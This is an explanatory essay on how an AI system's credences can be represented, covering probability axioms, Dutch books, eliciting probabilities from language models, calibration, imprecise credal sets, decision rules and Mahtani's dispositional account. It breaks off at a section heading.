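# Representing an AI system's credences as points, intervals or betting dispositions

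## What does it mean to give a claim a probability?

A language model will give a probability for almost any claim if asked, but the number can depend on how the question is worded. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, how likely it was that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. The answer was 3 per cent. In a separate conversation, they asked the equivalent question of how likely it was that the death toll from such conflict would reach four figures before 2027, and the answer was 10 per cent. Part of that gap may be chance, since the model generates text partly at random and might not repeat either answer. But a user who asks only once cannot tell what answer another wording would have produced.

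This matters to anyone who has to act on the answer. Suppose a relief agency can stock a warehouse near the border for $1 million, and the stock would save it $20 million if the fighting reached that scale. The usual way to decide is by expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. At 3 per cent the expected saving is $600,000, less than the stock costs. At 10 per cent it is $2 million, and the agency should go ahead. The break-even point is 5 per cent, so the two wordings lead to opposite decisions. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that people increasingly bring such decisions to language models and may trust that the forecasts come from one coherent picture of the world. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) states that forecasts are most valuable as inputs to decisions,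 and that numbers that contradict each other offer little clarity.

If the model has a degree of belief, the main accounts of what that is come from philosophers who wrote about human agents long before language models existed.

### Credence and the rules of probability

Beliefs come in different strengths. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a speaker is fairly confident that she will live to give her next conference talk and less confident that it will go well. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and place it on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's credences together make up its credal state.

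Some credences are easy to work out. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani starts with a shuffled pack of cards. Six of the 52 cards are red picture cards, so one's credence that the top card is one of them should be 6/52, or about 0.115. She then asks for the reader's credence that she has a cup of tea beside her computer as she types. There is no obvious way to calculate this, and perhaps no number comes to mind.

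On the classical view, a rational agent has a number for the tea as well, and all the agent's numbers together form a probability function, which means that they satisfy three conditions (the axioms of probability). No claim gets a number below 0. A claim that must be true gets 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of a claim and its negation therefore add up to 1, because exactly one of them must be true.

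The axioms attach numbers to claims, and in this framework a claim is the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same situations therefore express the same claim and get the same number. A single probability function cannot give the claim about India and Pakistan both of Gemini's values, 3 per cent and 10 per cent. Filbry and colleagues treat agreement between equivalent wordings as a precondition for the other tests of coherence, because the axioms do not constrain numbers that belong to descriptions instead of events.

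### Betting rates and sure losses

The axioms do not specify which number a particular agent has. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed to infer it from the agent's bets. In his test, the agent names a rate, p, for some claim. The examiner then sets the stake, S, and decides which side of the bet the agent must take. The agent must either buy or sell, for p times S, a ticket that pays S if the claim is true. As Mahtani explains in *The Dispositional Account of Credence*, the agent has to choose the rate with care because they commit to it before the stake is settled.

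Suppose someone's credence in a claim is 0.5 but they announce 0.7. The examiner sets a stake of $10 and makes them buy, for $7, a ticket that pays $10 if the claim is true. They value the ticket at $5, so they expect to lose $2. If they announce 0.3 instead, the examiner can make them sell the same ticket for $3, again for an expected loss of $2. For a credence c, an announced probability p and a stake S, the agent's expected gain is S × (c − p), where a negative S means that the agent sells. Because the examiner chooses the sign of S, the agent can be sure of avoiding an expected loss only by announcing p = c.

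The arithmetic assumes that the agent values money in proportion to its amount and is willing to bet. Mahtani mentions an agent with a moral objection to betting, who might refuse to answer or name a rate at random, which would not indicate the agent's credence. De Finetti defined the agent's degree of probability as the rate the agent names. One could instead treat the rate as a measurement of something that exists independently of betting, as a thermometer reading is a measurement of temperature. The choice hardly matters for an agent who would name the same rate every time. If the rate varies from one occasion to the next, the definition gives no single probability, whereas the measurement view allows that there may be one, which the rates measure imprecisely.

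Betting rates can also be inconsistent with one another. Filbry and colleagues give the example of an agent who prices a claim at 0.6 and its negation at 0.5. This agent would pay 1.10 for a ticket on each, though the two tickets together always pay exactly 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If the two prices had added up to 0.9, a bookmaker could have made a certain profit by buying both tickets from the agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 50 per cent to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55 per cent to a candidate who is not a Democrat winning it, so anyone betting at those rates would pay $1.05 for a certain dollar. An agent can also be exploited if it gives different rates for different wordings of the same claim. If it buys a $1 ticket at the 10 per cent rate and sells one at the 3 per cent rate, it loses 7 cents whatever happens between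 India and Pakistan.

The Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* records considerable debate about what he meant to show by it. De Finetti proved that a set of betting rates is open to a Dutch book exactly when no probability function fits it. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposed using this theorem to test language models. He sensibly restricted the test to questions that keep the model in one role, since it is unclear whether the answers a model gives when told to play a weather forecaster should be consistent with those it gives in another role.

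It is easy to read too much into whether a model passes or fails a coherence test. Andrews and Sarkar observe that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent but useless. They add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

### Three ways to represent a credal state

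The orthodox Bayesian view represents a rational agent's credences with one probability function, which assigns each claim a single number. On this view, Gemini's two answers are at best noisy readings of a single credence.

Imprecise probabilism allows your credences to be represented by a set of probability functions, the credal set, instead of a single function. Mahtani's example is the claim that your neighbour has a tin of sardines in her cupboard. If the functions in your set together assign this claim every value from 0.1 to 0.8, your credence in it is that range.

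Mahtani's own dispositional account is based on the bets the agent would make across many possible occasions, with the same evidence and no lapse of rationality. You might, on a whim, name 0.356 for the sardines on one occasion and 0.357 on another. Her model of the credal state, the "mega-set", includes the choices made on each occasion.

### Reading a probability off a language model

We can find out what probability a person gives a claim by asking them or offering a bet. There are more ways to do this with a language model, because it already computes probabilities of a certain kind. It writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the context, which is all the text available to the model: instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and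 whatever the model has written so far. A fresh context contains none of the model's earlier answers. When Filbry and colleagues put related questions to three models in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers were incoherent in almost every combination of model and test. Within a single conversation, where the earlier answers remained in the context, the figure for Gemini fell to 10 per cent.

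The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model to write one down. Any user can request this stated probability, since it requires no access to the model's internals. But the model generates the number as it does any other text, so the number can reflect patterns in how text is written. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the older model GPT-3 to state its confidence, it seemed to produce only percentages that had appeared in its training examples. In their survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note that people also say "65 per cent" when they mean roughly that, and warn that a machine's figures can suggest unsupported precision.

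A researcher with access to token probabilities doesn't need the model to state a number. The researcher can ask a question that calls for "Yes" or "No" and take the probability of "Yes" as the next token, rescaled so that the two options sum to 1. However, as Lin and colleagues identified early, token probabilities apply to particular wordings of a claim, not to the claim itself. If a model could express the right answer in twenty different ways, each may have a low probability even though the model almost never gives a wrong answer. To address this, they showed the model its own answer and measured the probability of "True" as the next token.

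One can also ask a model the same yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. The result depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the software picks a token. At temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. Say the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3. At temperature 1 about 70 answers in 100 will be "Yes"; at temperature 0.5 about 84 will be; and at temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token, all of them will be. The claim and what the model has learned about it are the same in each case, so a frequency means little without the temperature that produced it. If the model reasons at length before answering, the count is harder still to interpret, because it averages over many different lines of reasoning. Asking repeatedly for a *stated* probability is a different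 procedure, and the answers may vary very little. Andrews and Sarkar asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B for the same forecasts five times at temperature 1, and 95 per cent of the answers were identical all five times.

Finally, one can observe what the model chooses or recommends. This method is the most like De Finetti's test, though it need not involve money. *Pander Score* (2026) uses other language models to write 32 realistic requests for each claim. The requests are designed so that a model with a credence of 25 per cent would recommend different actions, or show a different level of caution, than one with a credence of 75 per cent. The tested model sees only the requests. But choices depend on values as well as credences. A model that advises a user to see a doctor may think illness is likely, or may only think that missing it would be terrible.

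These readings can give different probabilities for the same claim. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found a persistent gap between the confidence in models' token probabilities and the confidence they state. The stated confidence was less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. Deciding which reading is better, however, requires a way of grading them.

### Calibration and scoring

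A forecaster is calibrated if claims to which it gives 45 per cent turn out true 45 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. A forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing very little. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

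Scoring rules grade individual forecasts. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the truth value of the claim (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for a claim that proves true scores 0.04. The rule is useful because it is proper, meaning that agents get the best expected score by stating their actual credence. Someone with a credence of 0.5 expects a score of 0.25 if they state 0.5, and 0.29 if they state 0.7. In general, stating p with a credence of c adds (p − c)² to the expected score, which is zero only when p = c. Scoring by the absolute difference instead is not proper, because an agent with a credence of 0.6 would then get the best expected score by stating 1.

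A proper scoring rule uses penalties where De Finetti's test uses bets. Both give an agent that has a credence a reason to state it, but neither can show that the agent has one.

Neither a model's stated confidence nor its token probabilities consistently get the better Brier score (lower is better). Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on new kinds of question. On questions with several correct answers, its stated confidence scored 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probabilities of its answers. On multiplication and division, the token probabilities did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155 for stated confidence, which did no better than repeating one fixed percentage. The model is old, but the result is a good reason not to assume that either measure is the model's "real" probability.

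### Three kinds of interval

When an answer about uncertainty contains two numbers instead of one, it may mean any of several things.

An interval may be a range of probabilities for one claim. For example, someone might say that the probability of snow in London next New Year's Day is between 0.1 and 0.4. The claim is a yes-or-no matter, and the speaker declines to settle on a single probability for it. Imprecise probabilists have this kind of range in mind.

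An interval for an unknown quantity is different from an interval-valued credence, though the two look similar. In "There is a 90 per cent chance that between 0 and 4 centimetres of snow will fall", the range is of depths, and the probability is a single precise number. An orthodox Bayesian with one probability function can produce any number of such intervals. A wide interval of this kind shows uncertainty about the depth and involves no imprecision in the credences.

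The remaining case, a probability distribution over probabilities, causes the most trouble. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one with a 0.2 chance of landing heads and the other with a 0.8 chance, and you draw one at random. You don't know the drawn coin's chance of heads, but you know how likely each possible chance is, so you can average them. Half of 0.2 plus half of 0.8 gives a credence of exactly 0.5 that the next toss lands heads. Mahtani uses a similar bag, with many coins whose biases balance out, to draw a contrast with a coin whose chance of heads you know *only* to be somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. You can't take an average for that coin because you don't know how to weight its possible chances.

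The distribution still determines how your credence should change with new evidence, which the bare 0.5 does not. If you toss the coin from the two-coin bag once and see heads, you should now be 80 per cent confident that you hold the coin biased towards heads, which raises your credence in heads on the next toss to 0.68. With a coin you know to be fair, it would have stayed at 0.5, so two agents who give the same probability today can rightly give different ones after one more piece of evidence.

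A phrase such as "3 to 10 per cent" does not show which of these a speaker means. Gemini gave the figures 3 and 10 per cent in two separate conversations, and as they stand they are none of these. Treating them as the ends of a range, or as scattered readings of one number, requires an argument.

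## How does a set of probability functions represent uncertainty?

Imprecise probabilism grew out of cases in which the evidence seems too thin to support any one number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against the view but gives a good example of such a case. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? You have no statistics on what such people carry, and 54 per cent seems no better an answer than 18 or 91. More computing power would not help, because you lack evidence. Defenders of imprecise probabilism would say that your credence should be a range, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.8.

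Elga thinks we shouldn't represent uncertainty with a range of probabilities, because an agent with such a range has no good way of choosing between bets. But the toothpaste example is not the only argument for ranges.

### The case against a single number

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, considers your credence that it will rain in London at midday on New Year's Day 2025, which was then years away. If pressed, you could choose between 0.424 and 0.425, but it is hard to see what fact about you would make either number the right one. You might fall back on 0.5 as the natural number for a claim you know little about. Mahtani replies that rain at both 11.50 and midday is presumably less likely than rain at midday, so you cannot give both claims 0.5, and you still need a number for one of them.

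Falling back on 0.5 applies the principle of indifference, the rule that you should divide your credence equally between possibilities when you have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how you list the possibilities. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes an urn of marbles whose colours you know nothing about. If the possibilities are "black" and "not black", the principle gives a credence of 1/2 that a marble drawn at random will be black. If they are the eleven colours that have basic names in English, it gives 1/11.

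A Bayesian with a single probability function may give heads 0.5 both for a coin she knows to be fair and for a coin whose bias she doesn't know, although she has a great deal of evidence for that number in the first case and almost none in the second. She can reply that the difference shows up in learning, as it did with the two-coin bag. That is a good reply, but it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the fair coin today, as many people do.

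The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the point with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue for the same prize. Many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, blue and yellow. For someone who maximises expected value, the first preference implies that r > b, and the second implies that b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probability function satisfies both conditions. A set of functions can give red exactly 1/3 and "blue or yellow" exactly 2/3 while giving blue anything from 0 to 2/3. The preferred bets are then the ones with known chances.

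The evidence from the Ellsberg choices is limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities notes experiments in which the pattern is less common than its fame suggests. It also reports a rival explanation, that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers you a bet may know something you don't. The choices are evidence that many people's beliefs don't fit a single probability function, but whether those people are being reasonable is a separate question.

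The same entry gives a better argument, to my mind the most telling of the group, which separates indecision from indifference.

Suppose you are undecided between a $100 ticket on toothpaste and a $100 ticket on another jellyfish. Adding a dollar to one ticket may well leave you undecided, whereas it would make you prefer that ticket if you were indifferent between the two. An agent with a single credence in each claim could be undecided only if the tickets' expected values differed by less than the extra dollar, and adding the dollar to one ticket would then make the agent prefer it.

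### Levi, Walley, Jeffrey and Joyce

Several philosophers and statisticians arrived at sets of probability functions for different reasons. Isaac Levi, who has defended them since the 1970s, argued that an agent who declines to give a number may know their own mind and have judged that the evidence doesn't warrant one. He distinguished this from having a precise credence but being unable to discover it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Levi also thought of the set as a record of unresolved conflict. He argued that a set containing two functions should also contain every weighted average of them (that is, it should be convex), because each average is a possible way to resolve the conflict.

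Requiring the set to be convex has awkward results. In *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, Bradley (2012) considers a coin that you know is strongly biased, though you don't know which way. A convex set that allows for both biases has to include a function that gives heads 0.5, a chance you can rule out. Averaging can also lose something the functions agree on. Suppose one function gives each of two claims 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the claims as independent, so that the probability of the pair is the product of the two. Their equal average gives each claim 1/2 but gives the pair 5/18 instead of 1/4, so it treats the claims as connected even though neither original function does.

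The statistician Peter Walley developed much of the mathematics. His 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* popularized the term "imprecise probabilities" and based a theory of inference on the prices at which an agent would buy and sell bets. He regarded lack of information as the most important source of imprecision.

Richard Jeffrey supported the view with more reservations. He observed that real people's preferences are incomplete, so infinitely many probability functions fit them. But he was willing to adopt an even distribution when he had a decision to make, and he gave sets only a minor role in decision theory. In his theory, even a complete ranking of preferences fits many different pairings of probabilities with values. This result supports the view less than it appears to because, as Jeffrey acknowledged, it has nothing to do with indecision. An agent with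 a complete ranking has a settled preference about everything.

James Joyce argues that your credences should be no sharper than your evidence, so a precise credence based on thin evidence is irrational. Other imprecise probabilists permit ranges without requiring them. As Mahtani explains, they would let you have a credence of exactly 0.35 in snow next New Year's Day. The difference matters when the agent has to learn.

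### What the set contains and what a range leaves out

The lower probability of a claim is the smallest probability that any function in a credal set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. (Strictly, these are the infimum and supremum, because a set such as "every number above 0.1" has no smallest member.) Each function's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1, so the upper probability of a claim is 1 minus the lower probability of its negation. If the range for "toothpaste" is 0.1 to 0.8, the range for "not toothpaste" is 0.2 to 0.9.

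Whatever is true of every function in the set is true of the agent. If they all assign rain a probability of at most 0.4, the agent's credence in rain is at most 0.4. Where the functions differ, there is no further fact about the agent's credence. Joyce compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions and whose collective view is what they all agree on.

The ranges only summarize the set, and they can hide some of this agreement. Suppose your range for snow in London on New Year's Day is 0.1 to 0.4, and your range for snow in Edinburgh is 0.2 to 0.5. The ranges alone allow for a function that gives London 0.35 and Edinburgh 0.25. But if every function in your set gives Edinburgh exactly 0.1 more than London, then you are definitely more confident of snow in Edinburgh, even though the ranges overlap.

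Keeping only the range of probabilities for each event discards information that can affect what a bet is worth. If a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, then its chance of tails has the same range. Suppose one ticket pays $1 on heads and another pays $1 on tails. Someone who saw only the ranges might value the pair at anything from 40 cents to $1.60. But the pair is worth exactly $1 under every function in the set, because exactly one ticket must pay.

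### Learning, and failing to learn

An agent with one probability function learns by conditioning. When it learns some evidence E, its new probability for a claim X is its old probability for X and E together, divided by its old probability for E. An agent with a credal set conditions each function in the set on E, and the results form the new set.

Take the two coins from the bag again, with their 0.2 and 0.8 chances of heads, but suppose you don't know how the coin in your hand was chosen. The functions in your set give between 0.3 and 0.7 to its being the coin biased towards heads. Your range for heads on the next toss is therefore 0.38 to 0.62. You toss the coin and see heads. The function that began at 0.3 now gives 0.63 to the heads-biased coin, and the one that began at 0.7 gives 0.90. Your range for the next toss becomes 0.58 to 0.74, which is both higher and narrower. (Conditioning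 can also widen a range, an effect called dilation.)

If your initial set contains functions that assign every probability from 0 to 1 to the coin being the heads-biased one, the functions that start at 0 or 1 stay there however many heads you see. The others shift upwards but still cover every value in between. Your probability of heads on the next toss therefore still ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 after ten heads in a row, or after a thousand. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

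This objection did not trouble Walley. He thought that one should expect to learn nothing from a state of total ignorance, but that one can learn perfectly well with an only slightly narrower set of functions. For example, if your functions give the heads-biased coin a probability between 0.01 and 0.99, ten heads in a row narrow your range for heads on the next toss to between 0.7999 and 0.8. Another proposal is to discard functions that made the evidence extremely improbable. One might reasonably discard a function that was certain of the tails-biased coin, because it gave ten heads a chance of about one in ten million.

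Walley's reply depends on an arbitrary number. Nothing in the evidence favours 0.01 over 0.001, and the reason for using a set was to avoid arbitrary numbers. Vallinder raises this problem against Joyce. If you must include every function compatible with your evidence, then before you have much evidence you must include almost all of them, and inertia will affect nearly everything you believe. He concludes that the choice of starting set has to be largely subjective, which gives up much of the claimed advantage over a Bayesian who picks a single starting function. This seems right as a criticism of Joyce's strict demand. It is a weaker objection to those who merely permit ranges, because they never claimed that the evidence alone would determine the set.

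### Buying prices and selling prices

Walley interpreted lower and upper probabilities as prices for buying and selling a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if your neighbour has sardines, and your range for that claim is 0.1 to 0.8. The lower probability is the most you would pay for the ticket, 10 cents. The upper probability is the least you would sell it for, 80 cents. At prices in between, you would neither buy nor sell.

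De Finetti had ruled this out by assumption. His test requires one rate for both sides of the bet, which makes sense only if anyone unwilling to buy at a price is happy to sell at it. The statistician C.A.B. Smith questioned that assumption in 1961, and Walley developed the theory without it. The remaining requirements are modest. They require you to accept any bet that can only win and refuse any that can only lose. They also require you to accept together any two bets you would accept separately, and to accept any positive multiple of a bet you would accept. Your buying prices meet these requirements exactly when they are the lowest values given by some set of probability functions. This theorem, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, is the counterpart of De Finetti's theorem about Dutch books.

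Bradley shows why the dropped assumption matters. His urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportion. A very cautious agent might pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if a yellow marble is drawn, since there may be none, and likewise for blue. On De Finetti's assumption, this agent should be glad to pay 90 cents for a $1 ticket against yellow, 90 cents for one against blue and 60 cents for one against red. The three tickets cost $2.40 and always pay exactly $2, because the marble drawn is one colour and not the other two. But the agent refused to bet on yellow for lack of evidence, which is no reason to bet heavily against it. An agent who declines to bet either way avoids the sure loss of 40 cents.

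An agent forced to choose a side of a bet at every price would have to follow the probability axioms or risk a sure loss. Bradley replies that forced choices are poor evidence of belief. If the only prices allowed were $0 and $1, an agent avoiding a sure loss would have to bet as though it were certain of everything, but we would not conclude that it was certain.

Buying and selling prices do not fully determine a credal set. For the coin whose chance of heads you know to be either 0.2 or 0.8, a set containing only those two values gives the same prices, for every bet on the next toss, as a set that also contains everything in between. These prices therefore cannot settle the dispute with Levi over convexity.

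### Choosing with a set

With one probability function, an agent can choose the option with the highest expected value. With a set, the functions may disagree about which option that is. Three rules for such cases recur in the literature:

- **E-admissibility**, the core of Levi's theory, permits an option if it has the highest expected value according to at least one function in the set.
- **Maximality** permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value according to every function.
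- **Maximin** requires the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

An agent whose probabilities for some claim H range from 0.1 to 0.8 might be offered a bet that loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. The bet's expected value is $12.50 at 0.1 and −$5 at 0.8, while refusing is worth $0 at any probability. E-admissibility permits both accepting and refusing, because each is best under some function in the set. Maximality also permits both, because neither is better under every function. Maximin requires the agent to refuse, because the worst expected value of accepting is −$5, which is less than $0.

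E-admissibility and maximality always permit the same choices when there are two options, but can differ when there are three. Suppose the same agent can take a ticket that pays $10 if H is true, a ticket that pays $10 if H is false, or $4 in cash.

| Option | Expected value across the set | E-admissibility | Maximality | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if H is true | $1 to $8 | permitted | permitted | ruled out |
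| $10 if H is false | $2 to $9 | permitted | permitted | ruled out |
| $4 in cash | $4 | ruled out | permitted | required |

Whatever the probability of H, one of the tickets is worth at least $5, so the cash is not the best choice under any function. But neither ticket is better than the cash under every function. Maximin requires taking the cash and E-admissibility forbids it, so the choice of rule can change what an agent with a credal set does.

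The rules also differ on practical decisions. Suppose the relief agency's credence in large-scale fighting were the range from 0.03 to 0.10. Without the stock, its expected loss is between $600,000 and $2 million. With the stock, it pays $1 million for certain. E-admissibility and maximality permit either choice. Under maximin, the agency should buy, since a certain cost of $1 million is better than a possible expected loss of $2 million. But suppose an investor with the same credence and nothing at risk in the region is offered a $20 million return if the fighting occurs, for the same $1 million. Under maximin, the investor should refuse, because the expected result could be a loss of $400,000. The choice under maximin therefore depends on what the agent already stands to lose, which matters for Elga's argument.

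### Elga's two bets

Elga offers an agent two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. Bet A, described above, loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows in advance that both will be offered, cares only about money, and will not change their opinion of H between the bets. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, since one will win $15 and the other will lose $10.

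An agent with a single credence x in H will always take at least one of bets A and B. The expected value of bet A is 15(1 − x) − 10x, or 15 − 25x, which is positive whenever x is below 0.6. The expected value of bet B is 15x − 10(1 − x), or 25x − 10, which is positive whenever x is above 0.4. Every value of x meets at least one of these conditions. The two expected values also always add up to $5, so at least one must be positive.

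For an agent with the range 0.1 to 0.8, bet A has an expected value anywhere from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B anywhere from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility and maximality, applied to each bet as it arrives, permit the agent to refuse A and then B. The agent would then end up with nothing, though accepting both bets would have guaranteed $5. Elga finds it absurd to call this perfectly rational, and he concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise credences.

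Elga admits that he has no further argument for anyone who doesn't find it absurd to refuse both bets. Levi didn't find it absurd, and held that a rational agent need not rely on the same probability function in two separate decisions. The philosopher Sarah Moss has described similar cases in which someone changes their mind between the offers, and refusing both looks reasonable. Mahtani accepts Moss's point but notes that it doesn't apply to Elga's case, because the bets come in quick succession and concern something hardly worth agonising over.

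### Replies to Elga

A defender of credal sets who agrees that refusing both bets is irrational needs a rule that forbids it. The simplest rule is to bet as if one's credence were the midpoint of the range, here 0.45. An agent who follows this rule accepts both bets. Elga objects that the rule defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence about the stranger's bag is too weak to justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is also too weak to justify valuing a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45.

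The midpoint rule is worse than that. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) acknowledges, crediting Moss, that an agent who follows it may not bet like anyone with precise credences. Suppose exactly one of three claims must be true, and the set contains three functions, each of which gives 0.8 to a different claim and 0.1 to the other two. Each claim has a midpoint of 0.45, so the agent would pay up to $1.35 for three tickets, one on each claim, that together pay exactly $1.

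Another suggestion is that making a choice narrows your range of probabilities. Once you refuse bet A, you keep only the functions that favoured refusing it. Your range is then 0.6 to 0.8, so you will accept bet B. Elga objects that your opinion has changed without any new evidence. By the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat should make you more confident that it will rain.

One can leave the agent's beliefs alone and constrain its actions instead. On the planning proposal, an agent who refuses bet A forms a plan to accept bet B and sticks to it. On the sequence proposal, each refusal is permissible on its own, but refusing both bets is not. Elga answers both proposals with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused bet A, accepting or refusing bet B has the same monetary consequences as if nobody had offered her bet A. He doesn't see how rationality could require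 her to accept bet B in one case and not in the other, and he finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

The reply that led Elga to make a concession combines maximin with foresight. Suppose the agent knows that they will follow maximin throughout. If they have accepted bet A, they will also accept bet B, because accepting secures $5, while refusing leaves them with bet A alone and a worst expected value of −$5. If they have refused bet A, they will also refuse bet B, because accepting has a worst expected value of −$7.50 and refusing is worth $0. So when bet A arrives, the agent can see that they are choosing between both bets and neither, and maximin favours both. Bet B is a gamble for someone who holds nothing and insurance for someone who holds bet A, just as the relief agency's stock was insurance for the agency and a gamble for the investor. Elga's objection about Sally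 therefore fails here, because an agent who cares about the worst expected value does face a different choice in the two cases.

Elga concedes that maximin escapes his original argument, but points out that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid receiving relevant information. Chandler, among others, used decision rules of this kind against Elga in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

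*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues instead that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and defends rules that permit an agent to refuse both bets. Seamus Bradley goes further in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, arguing that even if no decision rule worked, that would not show that credal sets misdescribe belief. Someone who cannot rank two goods, such as a career and a friendship, may also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, but few people conclude from this that all goods can be ranked. This is a fair point about the limits of Elga's argument, although it gives the agent no advice about the bets.

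### Mahtani's argument from unstable betting

Mahtani thinks that the foresight reply misdescribes the people whom imprecise probabilism was meant to describe. Suppose you can buy a ticket that pays $1 if some claim is true. If the claim is that a fair coin will land heads, you will reliably buy the ticket below 50 cents and refuse it above 50 cents, and you might go either way only at exactly 50 cents. If the claim is about rain years from now, you will waver over a whole range of prices. You might buy at 45 cents on a whim, but you could easily have refused with the same evidence and preferences. She compares this to guessing whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets. You will give an answer if there is a prize, but you could easily have given the other one.

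The foresight reply requires the agent to predict their own choices, which an agent who chooses on a whim cannot do. Bet B amounts to paying $10 for a ticket that returns $25 if H is true, or 40 cents on the dollar. That price is well inside the range from 0.1 to 0.8, where choices are unstable, so an agent considering bet A cannot work out what they will do about bet B. The same problem affects any rule that relies on the agent knowing their later choice. Defenders of maximin could say that it is only an approximate model of rational choice, or that the agent's credal state shifts from moment to moment. Either reply might reconcile maximin with wavering, but the agent still could not predict their later choices.

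She therefore strengthens Elga's challenge by requiring a satisfactory rule to allow unstable betting while still making it irrational to refuse both bets. E-admissibility and maximality allow unstable betting but also permit refusing both bets. Maximin with foresight forbids refusing both but requires stable choices, as does the midpoint rule.

The narrowing proposal fails because your choices can be unstable over time. Suppose you buy two tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, one for 50 cents and one for 51. Five minutes later the bookmaker says the slips have blown away and offers you both tickets again. Mahtani thinks you might now refuse them, on another whim. But if your first choice had narrowed your range to 0.51 and above, refusing the 50-cent ticket would be irrational.

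The planning and sequence proposals remain defensible. Their defenders can say that the two bets call for a plan, or form a single sequence, whereas the bookmaker's repeated offers do not. That would explain why someone who wavers over most bets does not refuse both of these when doing so would mean giving up $5. This reply does not answer Elga's question about Sally, which Mahtani leaves to the proposals' defenders.

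Her argument depends on treating unstable betting as a typical sign of imprecise credence. She allows for exceptions, such as an agent who arbitrarily adopts a policy of accepting every bet that the evidence doesn't settle. An agent who followed maximin as a fixed policy would also be predictable, and could use the foresight reply. A defender of maximin might therefore say that the rule describes only ideal agents. But ordinary people, who follow no such policy, would not refuse both bets either, and the defender has not explained why.

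Elga's own position faces the same difficulty. If precise credences are compatible with unstable betting, an agent who has them can still refuse both bets. If they require stable betting, nearly everyone is irrational, because nearly everyone wavers over the price of a bet. It would not help Elga to say that he means only a technical ideal of rationality, because refusing both bets is foolish in the everyday sense, and an ideal that almost nobody meets cannot explain why ordinary people avoid refusing both.

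## How does the dispositional account build credence from betting choices?

Mahtani's own account, in *The Dispositional Account of Credence* (published online in 2018), starts from the fact that people waver over the price of a bet. Like De Finetti, she holds that your credences depend on the bets you would make. She keeps his test but drops the assumption that you would name the same rate every time you took it.

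### From one betting rate to many

You can have a credence in a claim without ever having taken De Finetti's test, so his definition has to concern the rate you *would* name. Philosophers often analyse "would" using David Lewis's method, which is to consider the possible situations in which you take the test and which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. If you name 0.5 in all of them, then 0.5 is the rate you would name.

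De Finetti's definition works for HEADS, the claim that a coin you know to be fair will land heads on its next toss. But it implies that you have no credence in SARDINES, the claim that your neighbour has a tin of sardines. You choose a rate for SARDINES on a whim, saying 0.356 in some of the closest situations and 0.357 in others, so there is no single rate that you would name.

Mahtani avoids that conclusion by letting all the choices you would make in these situations, which she calls scenarios, jointly determine your credal state. The relevant scenarios are the closest ones in which you take De Finetti's test on one or more claims, have your actual evidence and preferences, and are no less rational than you actually are. This excludes rates you would name when drunk or after looking in the cupboard.

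### The mega-set

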